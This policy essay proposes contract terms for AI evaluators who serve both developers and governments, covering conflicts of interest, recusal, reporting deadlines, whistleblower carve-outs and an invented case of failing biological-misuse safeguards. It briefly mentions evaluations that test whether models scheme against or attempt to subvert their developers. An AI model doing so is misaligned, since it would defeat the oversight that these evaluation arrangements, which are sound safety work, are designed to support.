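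Back-checks are the remedy that developers and evaluators could adopt soonest, but Gujarat's 20% rate would be too low for AI evaluations. An auditor there who falsified readings on ten visits had about an 89% chance of facing at least one check (1 − 0.8^10). An AI evaluator that publishes two major reports a year would have only a 36% chance in a year, even if it falsified both. Back-checkers should instead check every major report and repeat a random fifth of the tests within it. This requires repeatable tests, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that these and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Publishing more of the evidence, as Cotra recommends, would also let other researchers do some of the checking for free.

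None of these remedies deals directly with friendships and marriages. The European rule for ship surveyors does, by keeping people with such links off the job, and an evaluator could apply it to each assignment. METR could keep staff with close ties to Anthropic off its Anthropic work and publish how many people it excluded, without naming them. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public, which would let someone outside its social circle check that number. METR has about 35 employees, so the rule might exclude some of the people who understand Anthropic's systems best.

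## Contract terms for an evaluator with duties to both sides, tested on one finding

A rule that keeps staff with close ties off an assignment works only if someone can enforce it, and until there is a law, that requires a contract. An evaluator that serves a developer and a government has at least two contracts, which must be consistent. A developer's permission to warn an official is of little use if the official's contract stops the evaluator from telling the developer anything. The simplest solution is to write the reporting terms once and attach them to both contracts, so that each client can read what the evaluator has promised the other.

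Existing proposals mostly deal with the developer's side. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, want the agreement to cover access, the handling of secret information, and the evaluator's independence and legal protection. Apollo Research's principles for embedded evaluations, published the same month, address a narrower danger, a model scheming against its developer. Apollo calls them a minimal starting point and warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in development decisions. A contract can get a finding to managers, their board and an official in time for them to act, though it can't make managers take the finding seriously.

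### Disclosure, information barriers and recusal

Before signing, the evaluator should tell each client who its other clients are, what it does for them and who pays, and it should update the list whenever it changes. Disclosure takes little effort but will lose the evaluator some work, because a developer may not want rivals to know it is having a model tested. In that case the evaluator can describe the client as "another frontier developer". It should turn down a government contract whose existence it must hide, since its other clients couldn't judge the conflict.

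The disclosure should include past jobs and job offers. AEF-1, the published standard for evaluation terms, includes a question about whether any staff on an evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses people who recently left a developer or are about to join one. METR answered "No" for its November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, although one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. This information seems to come from METR's own disclosures, so METR wasn't hiding the talks, but the standard's question didn't cover them. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months, and the same period would be reasonable here.

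The list should also include investors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't by itself rule out the work.

An information barrier keeps the people who know one client's secrets away from the people who work for another. Each team has its own computers, storage and meetings, and the evaluator logs who opens what. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a sensible default in which every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy and anyone who wants to lower the level has to justify it. The main burden is staffing, since two separate teams of six would take up a third of the employees at an evaluator the size of METR.

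A perfect barrier would also do harm, because the team that finds a weakness in one developer's model couldn't warn the team working on another's. Investment banks have a similar problem, and keep a small compliance group that can see both sides of the barrier between their advisers and their traders. An evaluator could appoint a conflicts officer to do the same. Either team could tell the officer what type of flaw it had found, and the officer could give the other team a general warning without naming the client. Every client would have to consent to this in advance.

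Recusal means taking a person with a conflict of interest off a piece of work. Apollo Research recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. It also refuses pay that depends on results, and doesn't take separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market rate, which suggests that developers pay for at least some of its evaluations. Its published recusal rule covers only financial interests. A contract should extend the rule to close relationships and discussions about future jobs, and the conflicts officer should decide doubtful cases, since people are bad at judging their own conflicts.

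Charnock and colleagues think strict recusal, which would exclude everyone with a past connection to a frontier developer, would be impractical because so few people have the expertise. They suggest that colleagues who don't work inside the developer should review the embedded team's findings from time to time. Such reviews are an easy substitute where recusal is impractical, though colleagues may be reluctant to contradict one another.

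### A ranked list of duties

Clients will sometimes give instructions that an evaluator can't follow at the same time. If it has to choose on the day, it will be tempted to please whichever client it most needs. Both contracts should therefore contain the same ranking, for example:

1. Obey the law, including lawful classification and any legal duty to report.
2. Warn people who can prevent imminent and serious harm.
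3. Report serious findings to the named recipients by the agreed deadlines.
4. Tell the public the main conclusions, and whether anything important is missing.
5. Keep each client's secrets.
6. Follow each client's other instructions, such as those about scope and scheduling.

Confidentiality ranks fifth, but it still covers nearly everything an evaluator learns, because most of that information doesn't affect the first four duties. Even a warning under the second duty should contain only what the recipient needs. Engineers already work under a similar ranking. The ethics code of America's National Society of Professional Engineers puts public safety first. If engineers warn of a danger to life and are overruled, the code requires them to notify their client and "such other authority as may be appropriate".

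Putting the law first is a concession, since a government could classify a finding to block the warning that the second duty requires. But a contract can't override the law, and an evaluator that pretended otherwise would mislead its other clients. A developer that knows protecting its secrets ranks fifth may also volunteer less information.

### Recipients and deadlines

The contract should name recipients by office and give each a deputy, so that a warning isn't delayed when someone is away. At the developer, Charnock and colleagues want one senior employee to be accountable for responding to findings, and want serious or unresolved findings to go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In government, the recipient should be someone responsible for safety who has no role in intelligence work or in buying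 AI systems.

Charnock and colleagues would involve a government only if a particularly serious concern remains after the developer's own oversight has failed. This is polite to developers and keeps trivial matters away from officials, but it is too slow for a finding made shortly before a release, because the evaluator may not learn that the board has failed until the model is on sale. Telling the official within a couple of days seems better, even if the evaluator says only that the developer is working on a problem.

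The deadlines need a definite starting point, and Apollo's method of testing stated claims can help define one. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo will test four claims at OpenAI, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A contract could list such claims and start the deadlines once the evaluator has repeated a result that contradicts one of them. It would also need a general clause for dangers that no claim mentions. The contract can then borrow Section 10A's rule for auditors, so that the evaluator notifies the official itself if it receives no copy of the developer's notice. Publication would follow the deadlines already proposed for each kind of finding, such as 30 days for a weak safeguard.

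Any written report can also become evidence in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues mention that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on its data breach. A developer's lawyers will therefore want warnings to be short and oral. The contract can partly address this concern by requiring the evaluator to tell the developer about any legal demand for the evaluator's documents, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep them confidential. The warnings should still be in writing so that there is proof of when they arrived.

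### The rights to mention a gap and to resign

OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. An evaluator with two clients needs the same right in its contract with its government client. It should also be able to say that a developer refused it access to something, and whether the developer gave a reason.

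A government may object that admitting to a gap would reveal a secret. The evaluator could then adapt a method used by some internet companies, which regularly state that they have received no secret orders for users' data and drop the statement if it stops being true. The evaluator could end each report by stating that no client had made it withhold anything important to the conclusions. If the statement disappeared, readers would know to treat the conclusions with caution. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this, and readers might imagine something much worse than the truth.

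If nothing else works, the evaluator can resign publicly. The contract should let it announce the date of its resignation and which duty it could no longer carry out, without giving details. Disclosure rules are stronger for financial auditors. When the auditor of a listed American company resigns, the company must announce it within four business days, disclose certain disagreements with the auditor, and publish a letter in which the auditor says whether it agrees with the company's account.

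An evaluator that resigns loses its access and perhaps its income, and the developer loses its most critical observer. The evaluator can also resign only once per client. A threat to resign is more believable if the developer has paid several months in advance, or if the evaluator has other clients. Reporting duties should outlast the contract, whoever ends it. Charnock and colleagues mention that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. That might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but it would restore the veto that the other clauses remove.

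### A ban on working at two developers

The ban that negotiators discussed in October would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. It responds to a real problem, because embedded evaluators pick up know-how that is never written down, such as how engineers approach security problems, and may overhear things outside the agreed scope. They can't hand this knowledge back when a project ends, and barriers between computers won't stop them from remembering it.

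But developers already face a greater risk of leaks from their own employees. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators under strong enough restrictions could pose less risk than employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. In California, where many developers are based, most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor are void.

How much the ban shrinks the pool of experts depends on whether it covers individuals or whole organisations. Suppose there are four qualified evaluators with 24 suitable staff each, and five developers that each want two embedded teams of six, each from a different evaluator. The ten teams need 60 of the 96 available staff, so there are enough people if the ban applies only to individuals. If it applies to organisations, each evaluator can serve only one developer, which leaves the fifth developer with no evaluator and the other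 four without a second opinion.

A ban on organisations would also make capture more likely. Each evaluator would depend on a single developer for its access and any fees for embedded work, and would find it hard to resign. Nobody could compare two developers from the inside or notice that both had made the same mistake.

It is reasonable to make individual evaluators wait perhaps six months after working inside one developer before they work inside a competitor. AI secrets go out of date quickly, so that wait probably protects a good deal of them. Developers could also have the right to object to particular evaluators. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, needs a state's consent to each inspector it assigns there, a rule meant partly to protect industrial secrets. Each developer should get only a few objections, or it could use them to exclude every critic.

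### Warning a government despite a confidentiality agreement

A carve-out is an exception written into a confidentiality agreement. This one would let the evaluator tell a named official about a serious finding without breaching the agreement. It has to be narrow for developers to accept it. Both sides agree beforehand on what counts as serious, the evaluator gives the official only the detail needed, and the developer normally gets the same message at the same time. The developer also promises not to sue over a warning made in good faith.

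Developers have two good reasons to dislike this clause. An official might leak the warning or use it for another purpose, which is a reason to choose the named official carefully. A company will also look worse than its rivals if they have hired evaluators without the clause, but that problem disappears if all evaluators insist on it, which is possible in a field this small. A developer may respond to the clause by showing evaluators less, and only a right of access, in the contract or in law, can prevent that.

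The carve-out is needed because the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 don't cover evaluators. Early drafts protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees, but the last amendment limited protection to employees, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that evaluation providers are not protected from retaliation for making a report or helping a government investigation.

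The law protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, developers may not prevent them from doing so. A developer's own red-teamer is therefore probably protected, while an outside evaluator doing the same work isn't. Even the employee's protection is limited. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though the employee can also sue.

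Embedded evaluators might be able to argue that they count as employees. LawAI thinks a court could accept this for contractors who work full time for one company over a long period. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) suggests that developers check their contractors' practices too, because California defines "employee" broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers. METR's six people in Anthropic's offices use company equipment, which helps the argument, but METR employs them and decides what they publish. No court has tested the argument, so no evaluator should rely on it when sending a warning.

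Other laws help in particular cases. An American rule forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation. This would cover an evaluator who believes that a developer has misled investors about safety. A 2016 federal law protects people from trade secret claims if they report a suspected violation of law to an official in confidence, though it may not stop a claim for breach of contract. The EU's whistleblower directive goes furthest, though it doesn't override classification. It covers people who work for a company's contractors, and protects them from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to reveal a breach of the law.

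All of these except SB 53's rule on catastrophic risk require a suspected violation of law, so they don't cover most findings of weak safeguards or dangerous capabilities. Contracts should preserve any whistleblowing rights that apply, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, but an American evaluator has few such rights for these two kinds of finding, so the contract has to create them.

### An invented case

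This case and its numbers are invented. An evaluator works under contract for a developer and a government institute. On a Monday, day 1, it tests a model that the developer plans to release on day 22. The safeguards that should stop the model from helping with biological weapons fail in 18 of 20 attempts. The testers suspect that a rival's model, already on sale, has the same weakness, because the two companies protect their models in similar ways. The developer's engineers need 13 days to repair the safeguards once they start, and the repaired safeguards still fail in 3 of 20 attempts.

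Under the first arrangement, the evaluator has signed a confidentiality agreement that lets it report the finding only to the developer. It tells the developer's safety engineers on day 2, and they start the repair on day 3. On day 8, an official from the institute asks on a routine call whether the evaluator has seen anything new in biology, and the evaluator replies that it can't discuss other clients' work. The repair is ready on day 16, and the evaluator sends the engineers its retest results on day 18. Managers decide that a fall from 90% to 15% is good enough. On day 19 they tell the board that testers found a problem and the company has dealt with it. The model goes on sale on day 22. The institute, the public and the rival have heard nothing, and the rival's customers can still get past its safeguards.

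The managers' decision is worse than it looks, because someone who tries ten times has about an 80% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.85^10) if each attempt independently has a 15% chance of success. The test also had only 20 attempts, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The evaluator can explain this to the engineers but has no right to tell the board.

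Under the second arrangement, the testers have security clearances and work from the institute's classified list of dangerous tasks. They report the finding to the institute on day 2, and the institute classifies it. From then on, the evaluator may not tell the developer anything about it. The evaluator's uncleared staff, who work in the developer's offices, keep helping to prepare the release.

Officials treat the weakness like a software flaw and follow the timetable of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The other agencies hear about it on day 3 and agree on day 10 that the developer should know. Writing a warning without classified details takes until day 16, when the developer and the rival both receive it. If the agencies had disagreed and used all the time the timetable allows, the developer might not have heard until about day 30. Even with the warning, the developer's engineers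 know only roughly where to look. If they find the weakness at once and start on day 17, the repair will be ready on day 30, eight days after the planned release. The developer's managers have to choose between delaying the release because of a vague warning and selling a model whose safeguards fail nine times in ten.

Under the third arrangement, both contracts contain the clauses described above, and the testers have never seen classified material:

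- **Day 1:** Two testers find the weakness and tell the evaluator's conflicts officer.
- **Day 2:** Two colleagues repeat the tests. By evening the developer's head of safety and a named board member have the full result.
- **Day 3:** The engineers start the repair. The developer has until the end of the day to tell the named official and send the evaluator a copy.
- **Day 4:** No copy has arrived, so the evaluator tells the official itself. The conflicts officer warns the rival about the type of safeguard, without naming the developer or the method.
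- **Day 8:** The rival replies that it has tested its model and found nothing. The conflicts officer asks the developer for permission to share the details.
- **Day 10:** The developer agrees, and the rival finds the weakness the same day.
- **Day 18:** The board member and the official receive the retest of the repaired safeguards when the managers do, along with the calculation about repeated attempts.
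- **Day 19:** The board decides whether to release the model.
- **Day 22:** If the release goes ahead, the evaluator's public report states that it leaves out one finding for now.
- **Day 32:** The evaluator publishes which safeguard failed, how badly, and what the developer did about it. It still keeps the method secret.

| | Developer-only agreement | Classified contract | The proposed clauses |
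|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's engineers know | Day 2 | Day 16, without details | Day 2 |
| Developer's board knows | Day 19, in the managers' words | Day 16 or later, if managers pass it on | Day 2, from the evaluator |
| The institute knows | Never, unless the developer tells it | Day 2 | Day 4 |
| The rival knows | Never | Day 16, without details | Day 4 in general; day 10 in detail |
| The public knows | Never | Never | Day 22 that something is missing; day 32 the conclusion |
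| Safeguards on day 22 | Fail in about 15% of attempts | Fail in about 90% of attempts | Fail in about 15% of attempts |
| Where it fails | Nobody outside can question the managers' decision or protect the rival's customers | The people who could repair the model hear too late | Nobody can stop the release; the rival's details depend on the developer's consent |

The proposed clauses make the model no safer on the day of release than the developer-only agreement does, unless the board or the official acts on what they know. The board may well decide to release it anyway, and an American official probably couldn't stop the release. The benefit to the rival's customers is more certain, but it depended on the developer, which could have refused on day 10 and left its competitor searching. A stricter contract would let the official decide, but a developer would be reluctant to sign it.

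The clauses also make a false alarm more damaging, because by day 4 it would have reached a board member, an official and a competitor. A second pair of testers therefore repeats the work on day 2, even though this takes a day. The evaluator needs four people who can test for biological misuse and have never worked from the institute's classified list. If one of the first two testers had used that list, the institute could claim the finding, the duty to obey the law would come first, and the case would go much as it did under the classified contract.
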